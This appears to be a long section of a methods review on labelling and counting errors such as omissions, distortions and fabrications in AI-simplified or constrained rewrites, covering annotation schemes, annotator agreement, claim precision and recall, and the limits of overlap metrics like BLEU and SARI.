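Newer models have also shown a conflict between following a rule and getting the facts right, though on a task with no source text. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field that publishes much of its best work at conferences. The models were not allowed to decline or leave fields blank. Each model did the task both with extended reasoning and with reasoning off or at its minimum.

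| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented papers, out of 250 | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |

The models broke the rule much less often with reasoning, but they distorted more of the facts. For example, a reasoning model listed a real conference paper as a journal article and made up the volume and page numbers. Violations fell by 62 and 40 percentage points, while distortions and inventions together rose by only about 9 and 12, so most of the improvement was real. GPT-5.2 also gave more fully accurate references with reasoning than without. Niimi's claim that the distortions show a fundamental limitation of reasoning therefore goes too far.

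The errors that did increase are harder to notice. Readers can easily see that a conference paper doesn't belong in a list of journal articles, but an entry with a false journal name appears to meet the request. A rewrite to a set reading level could hide errors in the same way. A readability checker will flag text that comes out at eighth grade when the target was sixth, but it would pass text that reached sixth grade by changing a diagnosis.

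Reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem in summaries either. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared 28 models and found that reasoning models wrote more complete and concise summaries than other models of similar size, but not more faithful ones. For one large Qwen model, faithfulness was slightly lower in the reasoning version (93.9 percent) than in the standard version (95.3 percent). The study did not test whether a reading level or length limit widens this gap.

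### When short and easy pull in opposite directions

Many requests set both a reading level and a length. These targets can conflict because one technical term often replaces a whole phrase of simpler words. "The drug treats hypertension" has four words and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.6. "The drug treats high blood pressure" has a grade of 0.5, but its six words would exceed a four-word limit.

Larger samples show the same tendency. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles in its own words, keeping all the substantive content and adding nothing. They set no length target. The rewrites were about 3 percent shorter on average, and their words were less common and 6 percent longer. The more the model shortened an article, the more the average word length tended to rise (correlation 0.30).

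A program trained on eye-tracking data predicted that readers would spend slightly less time on the rewrites overall but slightly more on each word. The predicted difference per word was under 4 milliseconds, and the program's typical error on other texts was about 15 milliseconds, so the per-word result needs testing with real readers.

Retkowski and Waibel did set length targets. When they asked Llama 3 8B for 50 words, the summaries had 6.39 characters per word, counting spaces and punctuation, compared with 6.15 when they asked for 200 words. The difference is only about 4 percent, but it is in the same direction.

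Neither result proves that the models chose harder words to save space. Cutting short words such as "the" and "of" raises the average word length even if the other words stay the same, and the instruction to use new wording may have led GPT-5.6 Terra to choose less common words. Still, the results agree with Romoff and colleagues' finding that much shorter versions of spine articles were harder to read than the originals.

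Whether the limit is set in sentences or words makes a bigger difference than these small changes in word length. In Retkowski and Waibel's experiment, lowering the limit from eight sentences to one added 28 words to the average sentence, enough to raise the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 11. With a word limit, the average sentence stayed at 20 to 22 words whether the target was 50 words or 200.

Asking for text that is both short and easy probably makes models vague more often than it makes them invent content. A model could replace "atrial fibrillation", which is short but hard, with "an uneven heartbeat that can lead to a stroke", which is easy but takes nine words. "Heart problem" is both short and easy, but it is the most likely of the three to change the source's meaning.

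## Labelling the errors in a rewritten text

"Heart problem" is shorter and easier than "atrial fibrillation", but someone has to decide whether using it in a rewrite counts as an error. Checking a rewrite involves many small decisions like this, and two careful people often make them differently. Researchers who want consistent results therefore give their annotators, the people who label the errors, a written scheme of error types and grades. The work usually goes like this:

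1. Match each sentence of the rewrite to the part of the source it comes from.
2. Mark everything that the rewrite adds, leaves out or changes.
3. Give each marked change a type, such as omission or distortion.
4. Rate how serious it is.
5. Have other people label the same text independently, then settle the differences.

### Insertion, deletion and substitution

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest scheme, which has three types of error. An insertion is information that appears only in the rewrite, a deletion is information that appears only in the source, and a substitution is information whose meaning changes in the rewrite. These roughly match unsupported content, omission and distortion. In the paper's examples, "I went on a trip" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska" (insertion), "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes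 "I bought it" (deletion), and a shelter's 100 cats become 200 (substitution).

Annotators grade every pair of sentences once for each type of change. A 0 means no change or a trivial one, a 1 means a real change that keeps the main idea, and a 2 means that the main idea is lost. Gibberish gets a separate mark. The researchers call everything above 0 an "error" for brevity, including changes that some readers would welcome.

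The researchers tried the scheme on simplifications by people as well as by models. One collection came from Newsela, whose professional editors rewrite news stories for several reading levels, and the other paired sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia. Online workers could take part only if they labelled at least 75 percent of a ten-pair practice set correctly. Three workers then graded each pair, and the majority grade counted. If all three disagreed about a type of error, the researchers dropped the pair for that type.

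| | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela, grade 1 | 20.2% | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| Newsela, grade 2 | 11.1% | 42.9% | 0.8% |
| Wikipedia, grade 1 | 6.3% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Wikipedia, grade 2 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Pairs with a majority grade | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

*The first four rows cover human-written simplifications in the test sets. In the last row, 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.*

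Annotators agreed most about deletions, probably because it is easier to notice missing content than to decide whether a meaning has changed. Agreement about substitutions was better than the low figure suggests, because annotators gave nearly every pair a 0 for substitution, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

According to the table, professional editors lost the main idea of 43 percent of the Newsela sentences. That figure is hard to believe, and the first step, matching the texts, partly explains it. The editors rewrote whole articles and could move information into a neighbouring sentence, where an annotator who sees one pair at a time can't find it. The moved information can also look like an insertion in a sentence that is faithful to the source. An annotator should therefore search the whole source before marking an addition, and the whole rewrite before marking an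 omission.

Deletions were more serious in sentences that had been shortened more, but insertions showed no such pattern. Newsela sentences with no deletion were about as long as their originals, while those with a grade 1 deletion were 35 percent shorter and those with a grade 2 deletion were 50 percent shorter.

The grades have a weakness for medical and legal texts, because a rewrite can keep the main idea and still do harm. In Lee and colleagues' study, the rewrite of the liver report no longer mentioned possible cancer, yet an annotator could reasonably give it a 1. A finer scale doesn't solve this. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) has annotators rate added and removed information from 1 to 5, with descriptions only for the two ends, but a 4 for removed information doesn't indicate whether the missing part was important. Medical and legal rewrites are better graded by what a reader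 might do differently because of the error.

### Fourteen types of error

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, sort errors into 14 types in four groups. The fluency group has five types for broken language, such as bad grammar or repeated sentences. The alignment group has two, for faulty formatting and for stray text such as a second question or answer. The other two groups contain seven types of content error.

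| Type | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | Leaves out something the reader needs | 19.56% |
| Out-of-scope generation | Adds something new that the reader doesn't need | 15.72% |
| Faithfulness hallucination | Contradicts the source | 13.54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Makes a statement too broad | 11.51% |
| Topic shift | Adds something off the topic | 5.72% |
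| Overspecification | Makes a statement too narrow, for example by turning "wildlife" into "polar bears" | 5.11% |
| Factuality hallucination | Contradicts general knowledge but not the source | 0.86% |
| No error | | 30.84% |

Ten annotators labelled 2,659 sentences and could mark several errors in one sentence. The 1,839 faulty sentences had an average of about one and a half labels each. The most common fluency error was faulty grammar or punctuation, which appeared in 9.06 percent of sentences.

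These percentages show which errors annotators found in a mixed set of older systems. They are not error rates for current models, and the distribution for one good model would look very different. The sentences come from systems entered in the 2024 round of SimpleText, a yearly contest in simplifying scientific texts at CLEF, a European evaluation forum. *Overview of the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Task 3* (Ermakova, Laimé and colleagues, 2024) lists the models the teams used, including GPT-2, T5, BART, GPT-3.5 and early Llama and Mistral models. Some entries barely worked. One, built on a small Phi-3 model, produced text that averaged 18 times the length of the source. In 17 of 36 entries, the output for at least a tenth of the source sentences included a whole sentence that shared no words with the source.

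"Faithfulness hallucination" covers only statements that contradict the source, which are mostly distortions, although the name suggests invented content. Most invented content would count as out-of-scope generation or topic shift.

The contest has since moved to a shorter list. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes its five categories: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. A shorter list is easier to apply, but this one has no category for omissions, so it can't replace the older scheme for anyone who needs to know what a rewrite lost.

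### One abstract, change by change

*Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reprints a rewrite by one of the 2024 systems. The source is a six-sentence abstract about enlarging digital images with a neural network that works out the values of the new pixels. A table labels each change and grades its severity from 0 to 2.

| Source sentence, in brief | Change | Label | Grade |
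|---|---|---|---|
| New devices make it more important to convert image resolution well | Splits the sentence and leaves the first half as a fragment | Grammar error only | 0 |
| The paper proposes a method for enlarging images | Adds "It will involve using a combination of high-speed imaging and high-resolution video" | Fabricated content | 2 |
| Jagged edges are one of the largest problems | Replaces "largest" with "biggest" | No error | 0 |
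| The same sentence | Adds "This is especially true when the image is enlarged, as in this case" | Unsupported content, mostly repetition | 1 |
| The method uses a neural network | Splits the sentence correctly | No error | 0 |
| The paper shows and evaluates the results | Adds "The results are compared to other studies and found to be inconclusive" | Fabricated content | 2 |
| The paper compares the method with conventional ones | Adds that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems" | Fabricated content | 2 |

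Four of the rewrite's twelve sentences are additions. None of the source's content is missing, so someone who checked only for omissions would pass it. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues explain that such additions can arise when a model is given one sentence at a time, simplifies it, and then continues with a plausible next one. Ermakova and colleagues, who first printed the example, call it an extreme case.

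A human reader spots the mental health sentence at once. The sentence about inconclusive results is more dangerous because many real abstracts end that way. It also shows why an added sentence may need more than one label. Its mention of a comparison loosely paraphrases the source, which refers to a comparison with conventional methods, but nothing in the source suggests that the results were inconclusive.

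Choosing among the 14 types is harder than spotting the additions. The sentence about video is out-of-scope generation because it is new and useless to the reader, and the one about mental health is a topic shift. An annotator might label the "inconclusive" sentence a faithfulness hallucination, on the grounds that it contradicts an implication in the source that the method worked. But the source only mentions that the researchers evaluated their results, so out-of-scope generation seems the better choice. In that case, none of the three fabrications falls under either type with "hallucination" in its name, and anyone who took the 0.86 percent for factuality hallucinations as the rate of invention would badly underestimate it.

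The contest's human-written version of the same abstract changes far more of the wording. For example, "interpolated pixels" become "newly generated pixels", and "conventional methods" become "traditional approaches". But it adds no new claims and contains at most one small distortion, which is that the neural network helps to "estimate" the pixel values, whereas in the source it determines the "optimal" ones.

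### When a definition counts as an error

In one example that Vendeville and colleagues give their annotators, the source sentence is about research on autonomous vehicles, and the rewrite explains that these are "vehicles that can fly". This is a factuality hallucination. If the rewrite had said that they are vehicles that drive themselves, the researchers would have called the addition a "clarification" and counted no error. Neither explanation is in the source, so both are insertions under the three-type scheme. Two teams using different schemes could therefore report very different numbers of errors for the same rewrite.

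A clarification must also be something the reader needs. An explanation of "autonomous" is a clarification in a rewrite for a ten-year-old, but out-of-scope generation in one for an engineer. Annotators therefore need to know who the rewrite is for, which the request often doesn't state.

The most practical solution is to label added explanations as elaborations and check separately whether each one is true. Nobody then has to decide in advance whether elaborations are errors. A hospital that forbids unsupported content can count them as errors, while a teacher who wants helpful explanations can leave them out of the count. Checking them requires an outside reference and, for medical or legal text, someone qualified to use it. If nobody can check an explanation, it should still be counted as unsupported.

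A true elaboration can still mislead because of where it appears. Suppose a rewrite of the invented drug trial said, "The drug lowered blood pressure. High blood pressure is a major cause of strokes." The second sentence is correct, but readers will probably conclude that the drug prevents strokes, which the trial did not study. It would be a mistake to label such a sentence a harmless elaboration just because it is true on its own.

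### Dropped qualifiers

Changing "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" could be labelled an omission, because the rewrite drops "may", or a distortion, because it makes a stronger claim than the source.

The published schemes don't settle how to label a lost qualifier that changes the meaning. Devaraj and colleagues treat it as a deletion, even when it reverses what the text allows. In one of their examples, a licence permits people to add certain cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. Without that phrase, the licence seems to permit adding them to the original version too. They grade this deletion as a 2.

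Vendeville and colleagues' overgeneralisation type fits better, since it includes leaving out qualifiers and conditions. But they also list some of the same examples under loss of informative content. In one, the source text states that aspirin reduced the risk of heart attack in people over 50 but not in younger patients, and the rewrite is only "It reduces the risk of heart attack". They also say that loss of content makes a text uninformative rather than misleading. By that standard, the aspirin sentence belongs only under overgeneralisation, because it could mislead a 30-year-old.

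When a rewrite drops words, a simple test is whether the source still supports the text that remains. The change is an omission if it does and a distortion if it doesn't.

| Source | Rewrite | Does the source support it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg more than placebo | Lowered blood pressure more than placebo | Yes | Omission |
| May reduce the risk | Reduces the risk | No | Distortion |
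| Reduced the risk in patients over 50 only | Reduces the risk | No | Distortion |
| The patient has atrial fibrillation | The patient has a heart problem | Yes | Omission |
| The drug does not cause atrial fibrillation | The drug does not cause heart problems | No | Distortion |

The last two rows answer the question about "heart problem": annotators have to judge the whole statement, not the phrase.

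### When a paraphrase becomes a new claim

Simplifying a text means changing its words, so an annotator can't mark every new word as an error. For one part of the contest, Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues used a rule close to this, automatically labelling a sentence as spurious if more than 10 percent of its words or word pieces had no match in the source. The rule can't distinguish a good paraphrase from invented content, and it labelled about 90 percent of the test sentences as spurious.

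*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a better test for whether rewriting has changed a claim's meaning. Annotators compared scientific claims with versions that a language model had reworded. When in doubt, they were to imagine checking both versions against a table or figure, and to count the meaning as changed if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other.

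The test works well on an example from the Newsela articles. The source calls Mutanabbi Street "a hotbed of dissent", and the simplified version says people hold protest marches there. Dissent can also take the form of books or speeches, so a street with dissent but no marches would fit the source but not the simplified version. Devaraj and colleagues graded the change as a 2.

It also catches a common error in summaries of medical research. A review found "no difference" in complication rates between two kinds of surgery, and a model rewrote this to say there was not enough evidence to tell whether there was an important difference. A large, precise trial with equal rates would support the first statement but not the second. The type of error is less clear, because Devaraj and colleagues use this pair as an example of insertion in one part of their paper and substitution in another.

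The test is too strict for lay readers, though, if applied literally. Under the guidelines by Wu and colleagues, changing "20%" to "20.0001%" alters the meaning, and so does adding "approximately". A plain-language leaflet that rounds 19.8 percent to "about one in five" would fail, although it would serve most patients better. Grading such a change as 0 records it without treating it as harmful.

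The test can also be too lenient, or at least hard to apply. The guidelines count changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as an acceptable difference in tone. But a method that wins nine comparisons out of ten arguably outperforms its rival without doing so consistently. If even the guidelines' own example answers are open to dispute, annotators will disagree.

### How much annotators disagree

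In one study, four members of the research team made 391 judgements on 282 rewritten claims and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8 percent of them. The rewrites ranged from inserting a single word to fully rewording the claim to impress reviewers. None aimed at an easier reading level, so the figure isn't an error rate for simplified text.

Two people judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 78.9 percent. That sounds high, but two people who both answer "unchanged" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa and similar measures correct for this:

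kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For these claims, 83 percent of the answers were "unchanged". Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree 0.83² + 0.17² = 72 percent of the time. The observed agreement was 79 percent, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.25. Wu and colleagues prefer another measure, AC1, in which chance agreement is 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28 percent, giving a score of 0.71. They conclude that annotators agreed that changes were uncommon but not on which claims had changed.

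Both annotators saw a change in 7 claims, only one did in 23, and neither did in 79. They therefore agreed on fewer than a quarter of the 30 claims that at least one of them flagged. Even the agreement that changes were uncommon is shaky, because one annotator flagged 4.7 percent of cases, which alone would suggest a very faithful model, while another flagged 32.7 percent.

Vendeville and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about the errors in simplified text. Five annotators labelled the same 104 items, chosen to include every type of error. Agreement beyond chance was 0.45 for alignment errors, 0.38 for fluency errors and 0.26 for simplification errors, which include omissions and overgeneralisation. It was only 0.02 for information errors, which include hallucinations. When a few items came up twice, two annotators gave the same answers both times, but another did so in only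 56 percent of cases.

Overlapping definitions probably account for some of this. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the source, but the researchers also define overgeneralisation as a change that makes a statement contradict the source. The first is in the information group and the second is in the simplification group, so two people can notice the same error and label it differently.

Annotators also disagree about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of texts. Their markings overlapped little. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on how strictly the researchers counted a match.

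Labels with low agreement still have some value, but a single annotator's count is weak evidence, and a small difference between two models may come from who did the labelling. This uncertainty carries over to any error rate calculated from the labels and to any program trained on them to detect errors.

### Rules for labelling

These rules should prevent the most common disagreements:

- Write down who the rewrite is for and what they will use it for before labelling anything.
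- Search the whole source before marking an addition, and the whole rewrite before marking an omission.
- Split a sentence into separate claims if only part of it is wrong.
- If words are missing, check whether the source supports what remains. Label the change an omission if it does and a distortion if it doesn't, but never both.
- If the wording is new, try to think of evidence that would support one version and not the other. If there is none, it is a paraphrase.
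- Label an added explanation as an elaboration only after someone has checked that it is true and doesn't suggest a false conclusion.
- Grade severity by what the reader might get wrong or do differently, and give harmless rounding a 0.
- Have everyone label the same practice texts and discuss the differences before the real work begins.
- Use at least two annotators who work independently and a third to settle disputes, and keep the original labels so that others can see how often they disagreed.

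## Counting errors and comparing texts of different length

After annotators label the errors in a set of rewrites, researchers can calculate an error rate per text, sentence, word or claim. When one set of texts is shorter than the other, it can have a higher error rate by one of these measures and a lower rate by another. Researchers can therefore use the same labels to conclude either that a tighter target increases errors or that it reduces them.

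### Four denominators

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether conversations with GPT-4 could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In one condition, they told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This cut its replies by about half, from an average of 1,226 words per conversation to 588. The number of specific factual claims, which another model extracted, fell by only a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, so the number of claims per 100 words rose from 2.1 to 3.0. GPT-4 mostly kept its evidence and cut its attempts to build rapport.

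The researchers did not score these claims for accuracy. Suppose that 5 percent of them were wrong in both conditions:

| Measure | Long replies | Short replies | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per conversation | 1.31 | 0.89 | Short |
| Conversations with at least one error | 74% | 60% | Short |
| Errors per 100 words | 0.11 | 0.15 | Long |
| Errors per 100 claims | 5 | 5 | Neither |

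The model is equally accurate in every row. The second row assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. This is roughly true of biographies written by GPT-4o, where Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, and none between errors in claims further apart.

Errors per text matter to a patient who receives one leaflet and wants to know whether it contains a mistake. Errors per claim are better for testing whether a tighter target makes a model less accurate. Errors per 100 words are hard to interpret because the number of claims per 100 words changes with the target. In the invented drug trial, the source makes about five claims in 29 words, while rewrite A makes two in 20. Plain wording and explanations take up space, so a rate per 100 words can make an easy-to-read rewrite look more accurate than it is.

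Counting by sentence has a similar problem, since splitting sentences is part of simplifying. If a model splits a sentence that contains one error into three, the rate drops from one error per sentence to one per three sentences, even though the text is no more accurate. When a model rewrote the abstract about enlarging images that Vendeville and colleagues reprint, four of the rewrite's 12 sentences were additions, or 33 percent. But the source had only six sentences, and the model added something after four of them, or 67 percent. Dividing by the number of source sentences is safer because the model can't change that number.

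The method of averaging can also change the result. Suppose one rewrite makes 2 claims and another makes 20, and each has one error. The average of the two error rates is 27.5 percent, but pooling the claims gives 2 errors in 22, or about 9 percent. The first method gives a very short text as much weight as a long one, so its result can vary widely when the target length is short. Either method is defensible if the same one is used for every target.

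### Claim precision and claim recall

Counting by claim gives two measures, one for what the rewrite adds and one for what it loses:

claim precision = claims in the rewrite that the source supports ÷ all claims in the rewrite

claim recall = claims in the source that the rewrite supports ÷ all claims in the source

Some researchers instead report a hallucination rate, which is 1 minus precision. *PRISM* (2026) uses this rate for both summaries and simplified texts. In its example, one hallucinated claim in five gives a rate of 0.2.

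The source in the drug example makes about five claims:

| Claim in the source | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| The participants were 1,204 adults with hypertension | Missing | Missing |
| The drug lowered systolic pressure more than placebo | Kept | Kept, loosely |
| The difference was 4 mmHg | Missing | Missing |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Missing | Missing |
| The trial did not study strokes | Kept | Missing |
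| **Claim recall** | **2/5** | **1/5** |
| **Claim precision** | **2/2** | **1/2** |

Rewrite A makes two claims, and the source supports both. Rewrite B also makes two, but the source doesn't support the one about preventing strokes. A strict checker would give B zero on both measures, because "The drug lowers blood pressure" is a distortion.

Precision is the share of the rewrite's claims that the source implies, and recall is the share of the source's claims that the rewrite implies. If "The patient has atrial fibrillation" becomes "The patient has a heart rhythm problem", precision is 1/1 because the first statement implies the second, but recall is 0/1 because the second doesn't imply the first. A model can therefore keep perfect precision by being vague, and a study that reports only a hallucination rate will not detect the lost detail.

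Useful explanations also lower precision. The sentence "A dummy pill looks like the real one but has no drug in it" would add two claims to rewrite A that are not in the source. Its precision would fall to 2/4, the same as that of rewrite B, which contains an invented claim about strokes.

*ReLay* (2026) describes a way to check claims in plain-language summaries of medical abstracts. A model sorts the claims into those that restate the abstract and those that explain or add background. A judge model then checks the first group against the abstract and the second against medical papers. The judge model agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9 percent of 77 sampled claims, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

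The sorting is the least reliable step. For example, "This helps prevent strokes" could be mistaken for background, because medical papers show that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. But a claim about the drug or the trial belongs in the first group, however plausible it sounds.

### Decisions that change the figures

Anyone who counts claims has to decide how finely to split a text, and there is no agreed standard. If the number of participants, their age group and their condition count as three claims instead of one, the source in the example has seven claims and rewrite A's recall falls from 40 to 29 percent. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tests a program for extracting claims from research papers, points out that no dataset lists every claim in a text. Its program splits text more finely than the lists it was compared with, so some valid claims had no match and the measured precision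 was probably too low.

Splitting a text into claims can also introduce errors. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) sensibly tells the model to write claims that each state one thing, make sense on their own and express uncertainty in the text's own words. "No evidence of pneumonia" must become a claim that doctors found no pneumonia. If a program changed "may reduce the risk" to "reduces the risk" while splitting the source, the comparison would miss the same distortion in the rewrite.

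Counting errors also requires a rule for when numbers match. For both precision and recall, the judge model in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) accepts a claim only if any numbers and dates in it match exactly. This rule suits drug doses but counts harmless rounding as an error.

The choice of which text supplies the claims for measuring recall matters as much. *TracSum* (2025) and *MAPLE* (2026), which both evaluate summaries of medical texts, take their claims from a human-written summary. That makes sense if the summary contains only what a reader needs, but human writers also add facts that aren't in the source, and a faithful rewrite would lose recall for leaving them out.

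*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) evaluates notes that a model writes from recorded consultations. It uses several model votes to decide whether the transcript supports each claim in the clinician's own note, and reports recall separately for supported and unsupported claims. Only a missing supported claim is the model's fault. The clinicians' notes averaged 19.1 claims and the generated ones 36.9, so ten percentage points of recall represent about two claims, while ten points of precision represent nearly four.

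Recall for a constrained rewrite is more informative if the essential claims in the source are marked before anyone sees a rewrite and recall is calculated for those alone. Recall against the whole source can't be high when the target is short, because a 200-word summary of a 2,000-word report has to omit most of its claims. If the essential claims in the drug example are the comparison with placebo, the size of the effect and the note about strokes, rewrite A keeps two of the three and rewrite B keeps one.

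### Why short texts look more faithful

Labelling whole texts as faithful or unfaithful tends to favour short ones, because they make fewer claims. If 5 percent of claims are wrong, a text with 10 claims has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a text with 40 claims has an 87 percent chance. The 50-word Arabic summaries that Alotaibi and colleagues tested had this advantage. The disagreement among their judge models is a separate problem.

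Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tried to correct for length statistically in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a study of systems that find relevant passages and answer questions from them. GPT-5.1 answered 50 questions under three instructions, with the same passages each time. It also scored each answer by the share of its claims that the passages supported.

| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Average score | Score adjusted for length |
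|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Before the adjustment, the answers with no length guidance scored highest, and the short answers scored well above the detailed ones. After the adjustment, the detailed answers scored highest and the short ones lowest.

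The adjustment uses a regression, which here means fitting a single line through all 150 scores:

predicted score = a + b × log(length in tokens)

adjusted score = actual score − predicted score + average of all the scores

The average of all the scores was 0.776. An adjusted score measures how far a group of answers was above or below the line. The table implies that the line predicted about 0.596 for the detailed answers, which scored 0.048 higher, and about 0.885 for the short answers, which scored 0.062 lower.

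Levy and colleagues conclude that the short answers scored better only because they had fewer claims to check. This doesn't follow, because the score is already the share of claims that are supported. If every claim had an 80 percent chance of being supported, answers of any length would average 0.80. The drop to 0.644 means that a larger share of the claims in the detailed answers were unsupported, and a reader would have seen those claims regardless of the adjusted score.

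Adjusting for length is also a problem in this design, because the instructions largely determined how long the answers were. Removing the effect of length therefore removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

A single line also fits the data poorly. Length had almost no correlation with the score among the short answers or among those with no length guidance (−0.06 in both groups). Longer answers clearly scored lower only among the detailed answers (−0.46). So there is little reason to think that a 40-token answer had an unfair advantage over a 62-token one, yet the adjustment lowered the short answers' average by 0.109.

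The researchers also fitted a version that accounts for the instruction and the set of questions, in which every extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 0.126. Applying that figure to the averages in the table gives the same order, but the detailed answers' lead over those with no length guidance shrinks to less than 0.02.

The effect of length can reverse depending on the prompt's wording. Elsewhere in the paper, a prompt for fuller answers included instructions to cite a passage for each claim and to say when the passages were insufficient. In one comparison, those answers averaged 0.774, while one-sentence answers to the same questions averaged 0.613. The instructions about evidence may have mattered more than the length.

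GPT-5.1 grading its own answers is less of a concern here because its scores on 50 other answers correlated fairly well with those of two human experts (0.83 and 0.77).

These results all concern question answering, where a model can stop once it has answered the question, whereas a rewrite has to cover the source. The detailed answers scored worst, 0.539, on SQuAD, a set of questions that a short phrase from one paragraph can usually answer. Asking for detail on such questions invites padding, as does setting a minimum length for a rewrite of a short notice. The experiment is a reason to avoid padding, but it doesn't show that longer rewrites are more faithful.

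A simpler way to handle length is to report the number of supported and unsupported claims. If a short rewrite has 9 supported claims and 1 unsupported one, and a long rewrite has 18 and 2, both have a precision of 90 percent, but the long one gives readers twice as many errors and twice as much correct information. Whoever commissioned the rewrite can decide which matters more.

### Separate counts for additions and omissions

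*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the main sections of consent forms written by DeepSeek-V4-pro with those written by physicians. The forms were for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital who were about to receive targeted drugs for rheumatic diseases. The model wrote a version for each patient from the medical record, and the physicians' versions came from the hospital's files. Two physicians checked every clinical statement against the patient's data, and a third settled disagreements.

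| Texts with at least one | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 |
| Omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) |
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |

The hallucinations were mainly inferences that the record didn't support but the model presented as facts about the patient. Many were medically plausible. If the model misstated something that was in the record, the reviewers generally counted it as an inaccuracy, which corresponds to a distortion.

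The model's texts had fewer omissions than the physicians' but more hallucinations, so the comparison depends on which error is counted. The model's advantage on omissions is uncertain because the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the two counts together would favour the physicians, but it would hide that a reviewer should check the model's texts for invented details and the physicians' for missing risk factors.

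General ratings barely reflected the model's hallucinations. Three rheumatologists, who didn't know which texts came from the model, gave its texts a median overall score of 60 and the physicians' texts 50. Their median rating for fidelity to the record was 4 for both, with no significant difference, even though more than a quarter of the model's texts contained a hallucination.

The percentages are per text, and the paper does not compare the texts' lengths. The model's texts covered risks, benefits and alternatives more fully, so they may have made more claims. But length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the physicians had made half as many claims and hallucinated at the same rate per claim, about ten of their texts would be expected to contain a hallucination, but none did. Both versions were drafted from a patient's record, so the 27.1 percent is not an error rate for rewriting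 a finished text.

### What overlap scores miss

Counting claims takes time, so many researchers use word-overlap scores instead. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the rewrite's words and short word sequences also appear in a human-written reference. SARI, designed for simplification, also uses the source text. It scores how closely the words that the rewrite adds, keeps and deletes match the choices of human simplifiers.

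Like ROUGE-2, neither score distinguishes an invented fact from an unexpected synonym. Suppose the human reference for the drug trial is identical to rewrite A. If a model produces the same 20 words and adds "It is safe", 20 of its 23 words match, or 87 percent. A faithful alternative is "Blood pressure fell further with the drug than with placebo. Nobody tested its effect on strokes." Only 6 of its 16 words match, or 38 percent. BLEU would be much higher for the version with the invented safety claim.

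*Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) makes the related criticism that a few references can't represent all the good ways to simplify a text. BLEU is especially unreliable for rewrites that split sentences. In *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport found little or no correlation between BLEU and human judgements of whether such rewrites preserved the meaning, and that simpler texts often got lower BLEU scores.

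Fabrication can raise an overlap score. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) prints a human-written lay summary of a medical review that ends by saying the researchers searched for papers in April 2022. Devaraj and colleagues' model often invented sentences of this kind. Such a sentence would match most of the words in the human-written one even if it gave the wrong month. The contest organisers mainly use summaries restricted to passages that match the abstract, which avoids this problem, but these cover only 37 of their 217 new abstracts.

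The organisers ranked the systems with SARI, BLEU and measures of length and readability, but warned that existing measures are "blind" to extra or distorted content. "Blind" is slightly too strong, because added words usually lower BLEU a little. But a low score could equally come from good paraphrasing.

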